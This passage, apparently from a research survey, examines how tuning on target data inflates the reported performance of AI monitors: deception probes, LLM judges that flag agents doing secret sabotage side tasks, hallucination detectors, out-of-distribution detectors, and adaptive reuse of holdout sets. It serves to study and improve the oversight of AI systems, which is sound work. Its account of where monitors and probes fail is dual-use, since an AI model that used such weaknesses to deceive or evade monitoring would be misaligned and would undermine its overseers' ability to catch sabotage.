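For probes trained on contrasting instructions, the wording of those instructions can matter more than any other setting. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They varied the instruction pair, the layer, the tokens and the set of facts the model stated after the instruction. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0% of the variance.

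These percentages depend on which options the researchers compared. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 instruction pairs, seven of them about behaviour that is not deceptive, such as joking. They tried only three layers, none of them early in the model. The choice of layer would probably have accounted for a larger percentage if they had included one as early as layer 4 of 80, where von Klinski and colleagues' instruction probe did so badly on role-play.

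Natarajan and colleagues then tested pairs aimed at 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. On each of ten datasets, the best of these beat the standard pair, by an average of 0.108 AUROC. For each dataset, they ran all the targeted probes and reported the highest score. This is selection on the test set, and they call it a post-hoc oracle in a revised version of the paper.

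They also chose one probe for all ten datasets, using 50 examples set aside from each of three of them, so even this choice used some target data. The probe's average gain was 0.032, about 30% of the 0.108.

The difference of 0.076 comes from both luck and the real benefit of having a separate probe for each dataset. Luck could have a large effect on the smallest dataset, which has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies. The best of 16 independent useless probes would average an AUROC of 0.64 there. Many of the real probes give similar scores, however, which reduces the effect of luck.

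Luck cannot explain the largest gain. On a dataset in which models face pressure to lie about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, while a probe trained on instructions about giving convenient but inaccurate answers scored 0.697. When Natarajan and colleagues repeatedly split this dataset in half and chose a probe on one half, they picked the same probe nine times out of ten. Across all the datasets, the probe chosen on one half was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. But both halves contain the same kind of deception, so this test does not remove the advantage of choosing a probe with information about the target data.

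### Matching a probe to a kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is too varied for one detector. They recommend that an organisation decide which kind it is worried about and train a probe for that kind. This is fair if the organisation decides before seeing test results. Someone worried that a model might hide its abilities could train a probe on instructions about concealment, test it once and report the score. But trying 16 probes on a dataset about hidden abilities and then explaining why the concealment probe scored best is oracle selection. With 16 labels, it is easy to find a plausible reason why almost any of them would score best.

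To test whether naming the kind in advance helps, they generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them. It was among the top three of the 16 probes on eight datasets, compared with three expected from a random choice, so the label does help predict which probe will do well. On the other eight, at least three probes did better than the matching one.

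The generated datasets also favour matching because the researchers told the model to deceive in the way the matching probe's instructions describe, though in different words. Real deception may not fit any of the 16 descriptions as closely. Results on generated data do not show that the 0.108 gain would hold on the original ten datasets, although the revised paper treats the experiment as confirmation that builders can achieve the oracle's performance in advance.

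Cooney and colleagues checked whether the targeted training data also produce a better general-purpose probe. They trained probes on these data for about 30 open models and tested them on lies with a wide range of motives. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for probes trained with the standard pair. The new data made the probe better on 10 models and worse on 19. This suggests that the variety of instructions has little value by itself. It is not evidence against matching, because the aim here was to cover many kinds of lie at once.

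### Judges tuned on synthetic transcripts

A language-model judge needs no training data, but its builder still needs examples to compare prompts. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic examples are good enough. They generated 1,000 transcripts with each of two methods, and half of each set showed an agent deceiving people while pursuing a harmful goal. They tested the judges on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. In half of these, the agent had completed a secret side task the researchers had assigned. The judges saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

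Storf and colleagues measured partial AUROC over false positive rates below 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. On synthetic transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.27 when it had to answer yes or no and 0.905 when it rated suspicion from 1 to 10. With a single yes-or-no answer, the operator can't make the monitor stricter.

The study compared 15 prompts on each of three judge models, all with the 1-to-10 scale. The combinations of prompt and model that did best on the two synthetic datasets scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the realistic transcripts. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic data also tended to do better on the realistic transcripts, so the synthetic data were a useful guide for choosing a prompt.

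Further tuning of the winning prompts mostly failed to help. Storf and colleagues tried rewriting them by hand after studying the errors, and they also tried two automatic optimisers. GEPA has a language model diagnose mistakes and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. Only manual rewriting significantly improved the test score, and only on one of the two synthetic datasets. The optimisers had to work with classification errors at a fixed threshold instead of partial AUROC, which may have limited them. But manual rewriting used partial AUROC and still did not improve the score on the other dataset.

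Storf and colleagues published an optimised prompt that suggests what went wrong. It gives detailed advice about content moderation, resource allocation and recruitment, topics that probably came from the synthetic transcripts. But the test agents were mostly running shell commands, configuring cloud services, editing code, and handling email and banking. Storf and colleagues also found that correcting one error by hand often caused others. For example, an instruction to be more suspicious of deleted files can make the judge more suspicious of every transcript.

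Tuning on transcripts from the test environments did no better. Storf and colleagues used 1,000 such transcripts, excluded from the test, to choose a prompt and judge model, then rewrote the prompt by hand once. The resulting monitor scored 0.81, a target-information advantage of about −0.04 to −0.06. This is surprising, because searching the same prompts with so many target examples should have found one about as good as those chosen on synthetic data. But the 1,000 transcripts covered only some of the test environments, and the rewriting may have made the prompt worse, so the result is weak evidence that target data are useless for tuning a judge.

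### Paying for the search

A builder who has labelled examples of the right behaviour can correct for the number of prompts tried. Jawad and colleagues generated 20 prompts from training data and measured the share of attacks each one missed on separate examples. They accepted a prompt only if they could be confident that its true miss rate was below a set limit. To account for the search, they divided the permitted chance of error, δ, by the number of prompts, *N*. If a prompt misses no attacks, the number of attack examples needed to accept it is given by the formula for Gao's thresholds, with δ/*N* in place of δ.

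With a limit of 10% and a 10% chance of error, a single prompt needs 22 attacks, 20 prompts need 51, and 1,000 prompts need 88. A large search therefore requires relatively few extra attacks. However, the builder must know *N*, the number of prompts, and fix the list of prompts before looking at the results.

In tests on two collections of prompt attacks, every accepted prompt stayed within its limit on new examples, though in 4 of 12 cases none of the 20 prompts was accepted. Ordinary optimisation gave no such assurance. With one judge model, GEPA's prompt missed 40% of the attacks in one collection, compared with 38% for the original prompt.

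Like the guarantee for Gao's thresholds, this one does not cover a new kind of behaviour, and it can stop holding over time. *PromptOps* (2026) describes judge drift, in which the verdicts from a fixed prompt match the intended human policy less and less as users, cases or the policy change. A builder who tuned the prompt on real traffic would then need fresh labels to find out how well it still works.

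## Detectors tuned separately for each dataset

Labels can shape a detector's results even if it has no trained weights and papers describe it as general or unsupervised. This happens when the builder fits a few settings separately to each test dataset. Each score then includes a target-information advantage, the gain from fitting settings to the target, even if the builder didn't use the test examples themselves for tuning. Readers can easily overlook this because the settings often appear only in an appendix.

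### One detector, two datasets

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers a question using supplied documents. The detector is meant to catch replies that contradict a correct document or add claims the document doesn't support. Its premise is that such replies occur when the model relies too much on facts stored in its weights and too little on the document.

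The detector measures both tendencies inside the model. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, ReDeEP finds the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, and measures how similar their activations are to those of the token the model is writing. Call this similarity E. Feed-forward layers are the parts that researchers believe store much of what a model has learned. For each of these, ReDeEP measures how much the layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. Call this change P. The score for one token is then

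token score = (sum of P over the chosen layers) − β × (sum of E over the chosen heads)

The score for a reply is the mean over its tokens, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

Someone must still choose how many heads and layers to include and how large β should be, and Sun and colleagues did so separately for each model and dataset. For RAGTruth, a collection of replies that people have checked for hallucinations, they used a validation set. For Dolly, here a set of tasks that each come with an accurate document, they used twofold validation, which normally means splitting the data in half and choosing the settings for each half on the other. However, they list only one group of settings per model. Either the same settings worked best on both halves, or the researchers chose the settings using both halves together, which would be selection on the test set.

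| Model | Settings for RAGTruth | Settings for Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 head, 10 layers, β = 0.2 | 4 heads, 3 layers, β = 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 heads, 17 layers, β = 0.6 | 4 heads, 5 layers, β = 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 heads, 30 layers, β = 0.4 | 1 head, 1 layer, β = 0.1 |

The settings for Llama 3 8B differ so much between the datasets that they almost describe two detectors, one that adds up nearly all of the model's 32 layers and one that reads a single layer. For this model, E alone did better than P alone on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.734 against 0.610, but P did slightly better on Dolly, at 0.633 against 0.611.

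In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 8B to test what happens when the settings come from the other dataset.

| Tested on | AUROC with its own settings | AUROC with the other dataset's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 0.622 | 0.501 |
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |

When tuned on RAGTruth, ReDeEP did no better than chance on Dolly. Tuning on Dolly and testing on RAGTruth lowered its score by only 0.031. The true positive rate on Dolly did not reveal this failure. It was 86.8% with either group of settings, because the alarm threshold was so low that the detector also flagged many truthful replies.

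The drop of 0.122 on Dolly is less certain than it looks. A true positive rate of 0.8684 is 33/38, so the dataset probably contains only about 38 hallucinated replies. With 38 positives, the standard error of an AUROC near chance is at least 0.047. If the errors under the two groups of settings are independent, the drop is at most 1.8 standard errors. The drop is more convincing if the errors are correlated, but nobody has reported the correlation. Sun and colleagues had also measured 0.670 for the same model with Dolly's own settings, 0.048 above the later result. Dubanowska and colleagues swapped the settings on only one model, the one whose published settings differ most between the datasets. The two Llama 2 models use the same β for both datasets, so their scores might drop less.

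Even so, a loss of this size would change how ReDeEP compares with other methods. Perplexity, one of the baselines Sun and colleagues tested, measures how improbable a reply is according to the model that wrote it, and it has no heads, layers or weights to choose. It scored 0.592 on Dolly for this model. ReDeEP scores higher than that with its Dolly settings but lower with its RAGTruth settings. Sun and colleagues also tuned the other baselines, within the ranges given in those methods' original papers, so ReDeEP was not the only method to benefit from target data.

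### A rule that knows only the task

Dubanowska and colleagues made a second criticism of ReDeEP, unrelated to its settings. RAGTruth mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. With Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every business description a hallucination and everything else truthful. The rule's AUROC was 0.712, while the two versions of ReDeEP scored 0.733 and 0.746.

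Within each task, ReDeEP did much worse. The version that scores individual tokens had an AUROC of 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, where it tended to rank truthful replies as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. Pooling the tasks raised the AUROC to 0.732, because replies from the task with the most hallucinations tended to get the highest scores. A detector could easily tell the tasks apart, since the business data come in a distinctive format that a linear probe on the model's last layer recognised perfectly.

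Tuning on a separate validation set would not solve this problem, because the task predicts the label in any random split of RAGTruth. That correlation may explain why the settings mattered so little on RAGTruth. If many combinations of heads and layers can distinguish the tasks, even settings tuned on Dolly would produce a respectable score. Dubanowska and colleagues did not test this explanation.

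They also found that methods with trained weights failed to transfer. A logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.795 on RAGTruth, above ReDeEP's 0.732. They report the regression at its best layer, so the 0.795 is slightly inflated if they picked that layer by test score. When they applied the RAGTruth versions to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the regression scored 0.514 and ReDeEP 0.516, both close to the 0.5 expected from chance. So although ReDeEP depends on its settings, it did no worse than the trained regression on new data. Testing on RAGTruth alone would not have revealed either failure.

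### A benchmark without a validation set

Image researchers met the same problem earlier. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about pictures. Its creators arranged the data so that the usual answer to a type of question differs between training and testing. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", most such test questions have the answer "no". A model that ignores the picture and gives the usual answer from training should therefore fail.

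The dataset came without a validation set, however, and almost all published methods used the test set as one. To show how much this matters, Teney and colleagues took a standard model and added a penalty with an adjustable weight during training. The penalty applies when the model answers a question correctly even though they replaced the picture with a random one, and is meant to stop the model from guessing without looking.

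| Weight of the penalty | Test accuracy | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | Accuracy on held-out training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

A penalty weight of 12 gave the highest overall accuracy on the test set, more than 16 percentage points above the model without a penalty. A builder with only training data would have seen accuracy fall as the weight rose and left the penalty out, so the whole gain depends on having looked at the test set.

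Almost all of the gain comes from yes/no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which are harder to guess, accuracy rose by 0.2 points. A large weight seems to teach the model little more than to avoid the most common training answer, which works very well when the test set reverses the training frequencies. Teney and colleagues showed how well this works with a program that doesn't use the image. It identifies the question type from the first words, then guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions right, more than any published method they list. A trained model that discards its top-ranked answer got 82.4%.

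So knowing one fact about the target, that the usual answers are reversed, added about 40 points on yes/no questions. A few labelled lies can similarly help the builder of a deception probe if they show that the probe ranks answers backwards, as some of von Klinski and colleagues' probes did.

The weight of 5 raised accuracy on the other questions by 2 points, and Teney and colleagues think a moderate penalty may bring a real improvement there. But a researcher who tunes for overall accuracy will choose the weight of 12 and lose most of that improvement.

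### Three selection rules compared

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the selection rule matters across the field of domain generalisation. Researchers in this field try to train a classifier on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, so that it works on a kind it has never seen, such as sketches. In many papers, researchers did not report how they had chosen their settings, so some may have used the test data to choose them.

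Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each method and each test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings and chose among them with three different rules:

- *Training-domain validation* sets aside part of every training domain, pools these parts, and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on the pool. It assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones.
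- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, repeats this for each training domain, and picks the settings with the best average. It assumes that the new domain differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.
- *Test-domain validation* picks the settings with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. This is an oracle selection.

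They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives results for ordinary training, which pools all the domains, and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that work with the same classifier in every domain.

| Selection rule | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
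|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

For ordinary training, choosing settings on test-domain data (the oracle) gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than choosing them on training-domain data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the oracle's settings on a fifth of the test domain's data and measured accuracy on the rest, so luck in the selection sample does not inflate this figure. It is a fairly clean estimate of how much access to test-domain data helps in choosing settings.

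The advantage was 6.5 points on Colored MNIST (tinted digits, with a relation between picture and label that changes across domains), 5.5 points on Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs), and between −0.4 and 0.4 points on four of the other five datasets. With this much variation, the average of 1.9 points is a poor guide to the advantage on a new dataset. The low average for leave-one-domain-out validation also comes mainly from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ordinary training scores 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle.

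The selection rule can also change which method scores higher. Under the oracle, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 points on Colored MNIST and was slightly ahead overall. With training-domain validation, it had no advantage on Colored MNIST and was a point behind overall. If a paper compared oracle-tuned IRM with ordinary training tuned on the training domains, IRM would appear to win by 2.2 points. Good settings for IRM evidently exist on Colored MNIST, but neither of the other two rules selected them.

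Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for unseen domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They argue that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the weights, because one could treat any weight as a setting. Like all learning, it needs an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and supplying that assumption is the difficult part of proposing such a method.

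By this standard ReDeEP is incomplete as a general detector, since Sun and colleagues give no way to choose the heads, layers and β for a dataset without labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still see incomplete methods as useful steps in a research programme. They would let researchers evaluate these methods with an oracle, provided the paper labels the result as such and limits access to the test domain. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. DomainBed allows each method 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings, and doesn't let researchers use test-domain accuracy to decide when to stop training.

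### Tuning an outlier detector without outliers

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are the clearest case of this problem, because they are meant to catch things their builders did not anticipate. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which flags images unlike those a classifier was trained on. ODIN changes each image slightly to make the classifier more confident, then flags the image if the classifier's confidence is still below a threshold. This works because familiar images usually gain more confidence from the change than unfamiliar ones. ODIN's other two settings are the size of the change and the temperature, a number that divides the classifier's raw outputs before they are turned into probabilities.

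Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each collection of outliers and tried 210 combinations of the two settings on them. They then tested on the remaining images. This is target-sample access, and the results were impressive. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the earlier method missed 34.7% of the outliers from one collection at a 5% false alarm rate, and ODIN missed 4.3%. (Liang and colleagues call this share a false positive rate, because they count familiar images as the positives.)

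They also checked whether the settings carried over, by tuning on one collection and testing on the others. For this network, the settings usually carried over. Six of the seven collections, including two of random noise, led to exactly the same settings. The exception was a collection of cropped photographs of scenes.

| Share of outliers missed | Earlier method | ODIN, tuned on the same collection | ODIN, tuned elsewhere |
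|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken TinyImageNet photographs | 40.7% | 7.5% | 7.5%, or 14.9% if tuned on the cropped scenes |
| Cropped scenes | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

In the worst of these cases, tuning on the wrong outliers doubled the share of outliers ODIN missed, but ODIN still missed less than half as many as the earlier method. The target labels were available but mostly unnecessary. Readers can know this only because Liang and colleagues published results for every pair of collections. Sun and colleagues published no such table for ReDeEP, so someone else had to run the experiment.

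ODIN's success does not extend to every later detector. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several recent ones on different collections of outliers and found that the choice of collection could change which detector came first. They propose to make the outliers from the training data. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick some of the classifier's categories at random and remove them from the training data.
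2. Train a new copy of the classifier on the remaining categories. Pictures from the removed categories are now unfamiliar to it.
3. Repeat this with other random choices, and find the detector settings that best separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures on average.
4. Use those settings on the original classifier.

They compared the result with OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that supplies outliers for tuning. The comparison covers five detectors on four image datasets, with separate scores for outliers that resemble the training data and outliers that don't, which gives 40 pairs of AUROCs. Tuning without outliers scored lower in 24 pairs and higher in 16. It lowered AUROC by 0.005 on average and by 0.034 at most.

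Detectors with more settings lost more on average. The average loss was close to zero for the three detectors with a single setting and 0.012 for the other two, which have three and seven settings. This would be expected if the supplied outliers contain useful information about the test, since tuning more settings can use more of that information.

On the two ImageNet datasets, too, the supplied outliers helped mainly when the test contained images from the same source. OpenOOD tunes these detectors on images from a collection called OpenImage-O, and its test with dissimilar outliers includes other images from that collection. Using the supplied outliers gave better results in all ten comparisons on that test, but worse results in eight of ten on the test with similar outliers, which contains nothing from OpenImage-O.

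Mondal and colleagues warn that their method would take a lot of compute for large language models, because step 2 retrains the whole network, 50 times for CIFAR-10. Probes need less compute because the builder can leave out one kind of deception and retrain only the probe, not the language model.

### Target data without labels

A builder can also learn about the target from unlabelled examples. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. A detector received the model's activations on easy questions with Alice-like names and had to detect the Bob-like behaviour on hard questions with new names.

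The best detector that judged each test question separately had a mean AUROC of 0.87 across the datasets. It measured how far a test question's activations were from those on the trusted questions, adjusting for how much the trusted activations varied in each direction. The best detector that could first examine the whole test set, without labels, had a mean AUROC of 0.94. It also used the directions in which activations varied more on the test questions than on the trusted ones.

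EleutherAI picked both winning detectors by their test results, so luck may account for part of the gap. Both detectors were nearly perfect on most datasets, so the advantage of seeing the test set must come largely from the few difficult ones.

An operator who stores a monitor's inputs will have unlabelled data like these, so using them is often fair. The benefit may be smaller in practice, however, because the test set contained many examples of one odd way of answering, enough to change the overall pattern of activations. If one conversation in a million is harmful, it will hardly affect the pattern. EleutherAI notes that examining a batch may not help if every anomaly is of a new type. Collecting a batch also takes time, so a monitor that must block a reply immediately can't rely on a batch that includes the attack in progress.

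### When target labels are legitimate

Tuning on the target dataset is sometimes reasonable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by collecting some labelled cartoons. An operator who wants to detect hallucinations about the company's own documents can likewise collect labelled examples. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label the Llama 3 8B replies, and a company could probably afford the same. For that operator, ReDeEP's score on Dolly with settings tuned for Dolly is a reasonable forecast of the detector's performance.

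But an operator who has labels could also use them to train a probe, so ReDeEP has to beat trained probes as well as methods that need no labels. On RAGTruth, the logistic regression scored 0.06 higher than ReDeEP. With only a few dozen labels, choosing three settings might work better than fitting a probe's thousands of weights, but a paper would need to show this with the number of labels it assumes.

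A score that depends on target labels reflects performance in a real deployment if the operator will have similar labels, in similar numbers, before relying on the monitor. Some common monitoring tasks meet this condition better than others.

| Task | Will the operator have target labels? |
|---|---|
| Requests for known kinds of misuse | Yes, from experts and real users. |
| Hallucinations about supplied documents | Yes. A person can check the reply against the document. |
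| Jailbreaks and hidden instructions in text | For known attacks, yes. For the next kind of attack, no. |
| Sabotage by an AI agent | Only from staged episodes and a few real incidents. |
| Strategic deception | Not yet, because the labels are too uncertain. |

How a jailbreak monitor should be tuned depends on what its builder claims. The builder may tune on a published attack if the claim is that the monitor catches that attack, but a claim about jailbreaks in general calls for tuning on some types and testing on others, because attackers will look for a type that the monitor misses. Sabotage is harder to classify. An operator can stage as many episodes as needed, and tuning on them is fair if the claim concerns staged sabotage. The score then overstates, by an unknown amount, how well the monitor would perform against a model that acts on its own initiative.

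Where the condition fails, an oracle score can still serve as an upper bound if the paper labels it as one. The highest test score among the candidate settings is, on average, at least the true score of the best one, so no rule for choosing among them could do better. The bound covers only the candidates the researcher tried, and it can fail when the researcher tunes on a small separate sample of target examples. In DomainBed, the oracle did worse than training-domain validation on one dataset, Office-Home, by 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

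An upper bound is most informative when it is low. If a deception probe scores only 0.6 with the layer, token position and threshold that work best on the target dataset, its builder can stop looking for a better way to choose those settings and work on the probe's training data instead. A score of 0.95 shows that good settings exist, but a builder without examples of the deception may have no way to find them.

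## Reusing one test set many times

The calculations for 32 layers or 20 prompts assume that the builder fixes the whole list before seeing any scores. In practice, a builder tests a probe, gets 0.78, suspects that averaging over tokens is diluting the signal, tries the highest token score instead, and continues from whichever version did better. This is adaptive data analysis, in which later choices depend on earlier results from the same data. It can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list, and the usual corrections for multiple comparisons don't account for it.

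### Why a fixed list is manageable

Take a monitor that someone chose without looking at the *n* test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, puts the probability that its measured accuracy is wrong by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2ε²*n*). For *k* such monitors, the probability that at least one is wrong by that much cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

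2*k* e^(−2ε²*n*)

With 200 examples and 95% confidence, one monitor's measured accuracy is within 9.6 percentage points of its true accuracy. For 32 monitors, all the measurements are within 13.4 points, and for 1,000 they are all within 16.3. The margin of error grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of monitors.

The bound requires each monitor to be fixed before anyone sees the sample. If the builder designs the second monitor in response to the first one's score, its design depends on the sample, and it tends to fit that sample better than others. The bound can still hold if *k* counts every monitor the builder might have produced. Suppose each test returns only "better" or "worse". Ten answers can lead to 1,024 different monitors, and 20 answers to about a million. The logarithm of that count grows in proportion to the number of tests, so after 500 tests the bound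 is 94 points, which is too loose to be useful.

The textbook remedy is to use a fresh sample for every choice that depends on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this divides the available data by the number of steps. A builder with 38 positive examples and five rounds of tuning would have seven or eight positives per round.

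### What one adaptive step can do

The loose bound reflects a real danger. Suppose a useless detector labels 200 test examples by tossing a coin, and the builder submits 100 such lists of labels and learns the accuracy of each. The best list would score about 59%. But the builder can do better by reversing every list that scored below 50% and letting all 100 lists vote on each example. After the reversals, a list agrees with the true label 52.8% of the time on average. These small advantages add up, and the majority vote is right on about

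Φ(2 × 0.028 × √100) = Φ(0.56) = 71%

of the test examples, where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. With 500 lists it would be right on 90%. On new examples it is still right half the time. Only the final vote depends on earlier answers, so a single adaptive step raised the score from 59% to 71%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used an attack of this kind to test competition leaderboards.

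Few builders would do this deliberately, but testing many components one at a time on the test set and then combining the ones that seemed to help is nearly the same procedure.

### Freedman's paradox and 500 useless attributes

The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the problem in a 1983 simulation. He generated variables with no relation to the outcome, kept those that looked significant on their own, and fitted a regression to them using the same data. The regression showed significant relationships, a result known as Freedman's paradox. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) modeled its own experiment on Freedman's simulation.

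Keeping only the variables that pass a test can make useless ones look highly significant. Of 100 useless variables, about five pass a 5% significance test by luck. The squared test statistic of a useless variable averages 1, but among those that pass it averages 5.6. In a large sample, a joint test of five typical variables that passed, ignoring the other 95, gives a p-value of about 0.00004.

Dwork and colleagues showed that a holdout set doesn't prevent this if the analyst consults it along the way. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. Their analyst worked as follows:

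1. Measure each attribute's correlation with the label, once on the training set and once on the holdout.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least one standard error from zero.
3. Of these, take the 500 with the largest training correlations.
4. Classify each example by adding up its 500 attributes, with the sign of each correlation as its weight.

The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. With 10,000 examples, the standard error of an accuracy is half a percentage point, so the result is about 26 standard errors above 50%. The best of 10,000 useless classifiers chosen before seeing the holdout would have an expected accuracy of at most 52.1% on it.

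One can predict the 63% as follows. About 5% of useless attributes pass step 2, so roughly 500 of the 10,000 survive. A survivor's holdout correlation averages 1.53 standard errors, or 0.0153, instead of zero. Adding up 500 such attributes moves the total an average of 7.6 units towards the correct label, with a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4 units. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63%.

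In step 2, the analyst confirms every attribute on the holdout, which makes the holdout unreliable for the final test even though the check looks like extra care. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validating the correlations would not help, because the analyst would still use the same data both to choose the attributes and to score the classifier.

The general formula for the holdout accuracy is Φ(1.53 × √(500/*n*)), where *n* is the number of examples in each set, so smaller samples inflate it much more. If the training and holdout sets had 200 examples each, the same 500 useless attributes would give a holdout accuracy of about 99%. A language model's activations at one layer also contain thousands of numbers, and a builder who screens them individually on the test set takes a similar risk, although correlations between the numbers would reduce the effect.

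### A holdout that reveals less

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst query the holdout set without accessing it directly. It can estimate any average over examples, such as a monitor's accuracy.

1. Set a threshold *T*, a noise level σ and a budget *B*, and add random noise to the threshold.
2. When the analyst submits a question, compute the average on the training set and on the holdout.
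3. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold, with some fresh noise added, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, subtract 1 from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the noise in the comparison is negligible. If a monitor's accuracy is 0.81 on the training set and 0.79 on the holdout, the analyst sees 0.81. The analyst already knew the training accuracy, so learns only that the two accuracies were close. If the accuracies are 0.90 and 0.78, the analyst sees something like 0.783 and the budget shrinks.

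When Thresholdout replaced the ordinary holdout, the 500-attribute classifier no longer appeared to work, and the reported accuracies were off by no more than about 0.04. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

The protection comes from differential privacy, a property that researchers devised to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one example changes the probability of each possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. To see why this limits overfitting, compare a holdout example with a fresh one from the same distribution, and imagine swapping them. The swapped situation is statistically identical to the original, but the swap can change the probability of the analyst arriving at any particular monitor by only a factor of e^ε.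 Therefore, on average,

accuracy on the holdout ≤ e^ε × accuracy on fresh data

If ε is 0.05 and the true accuracy is 80%, the holdout accuracy is at most 84.1% on average. Experts already knew this bound on the average, and Dwork and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds with high probability.

The argument works even if nobody knows the analyst's methods, because the result of further processing a private answer is also private. The privacy loss also adds up predictably over successive answers. For Thresholdout, the total is ε = 2*B*/(σ*n*), which doesn't depend on the number of questions because only answers that use up budget count toward it.

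### Two hundred examples are not enough

Thresholdout's guarantee covers *m* questions, however the analyst chooses them. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the analyst has asked *B* questions for which the training average was wrong by more than τ/2. Except for very large budgets, the constants in the proof require

*n* ≥ 1,536 × *B* × ln(4*m*/β) / τ²

Suppose a builder wants to test 32 monitors with a budget of one, and wants 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1. The formula requires about 1.2 million holdout examples. With 200 examples, a typical size for a monitor test set, the smallest error it can guarantee is 7.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 takes 48,000 examples, although answering "0.5" every time would achieve the same guarantee.

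These constants are much more cautious than necessary, and Dwork and colleagues used less noise in their experiment than the proof requires. But even with better constants, a small holdout needs a lot of noise, because one example among 200 has a large effect on an average and the noise has to hide it. Keeping ε at 0.05 with a budget of one requires σ = 0.2, and the noise in the step 3 comparison is four times that. With little noise, the holdout score of a monitor with a true accuracy of 80% would still differ from that accuracy by more than 0.04 about 16% of the time by chance, and each such case would use up budget.

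If a monitor is tested on an unfamiliar behaviour, such as when the training set contains instructed lies and the holdout contains sabotage, the two averages will also often differ even without overfitting. Nearly every question will then use up some of the budget. The builder would need a second set of sabotage examples to use in place of the training set.

### Limits that no algorithm can avoid

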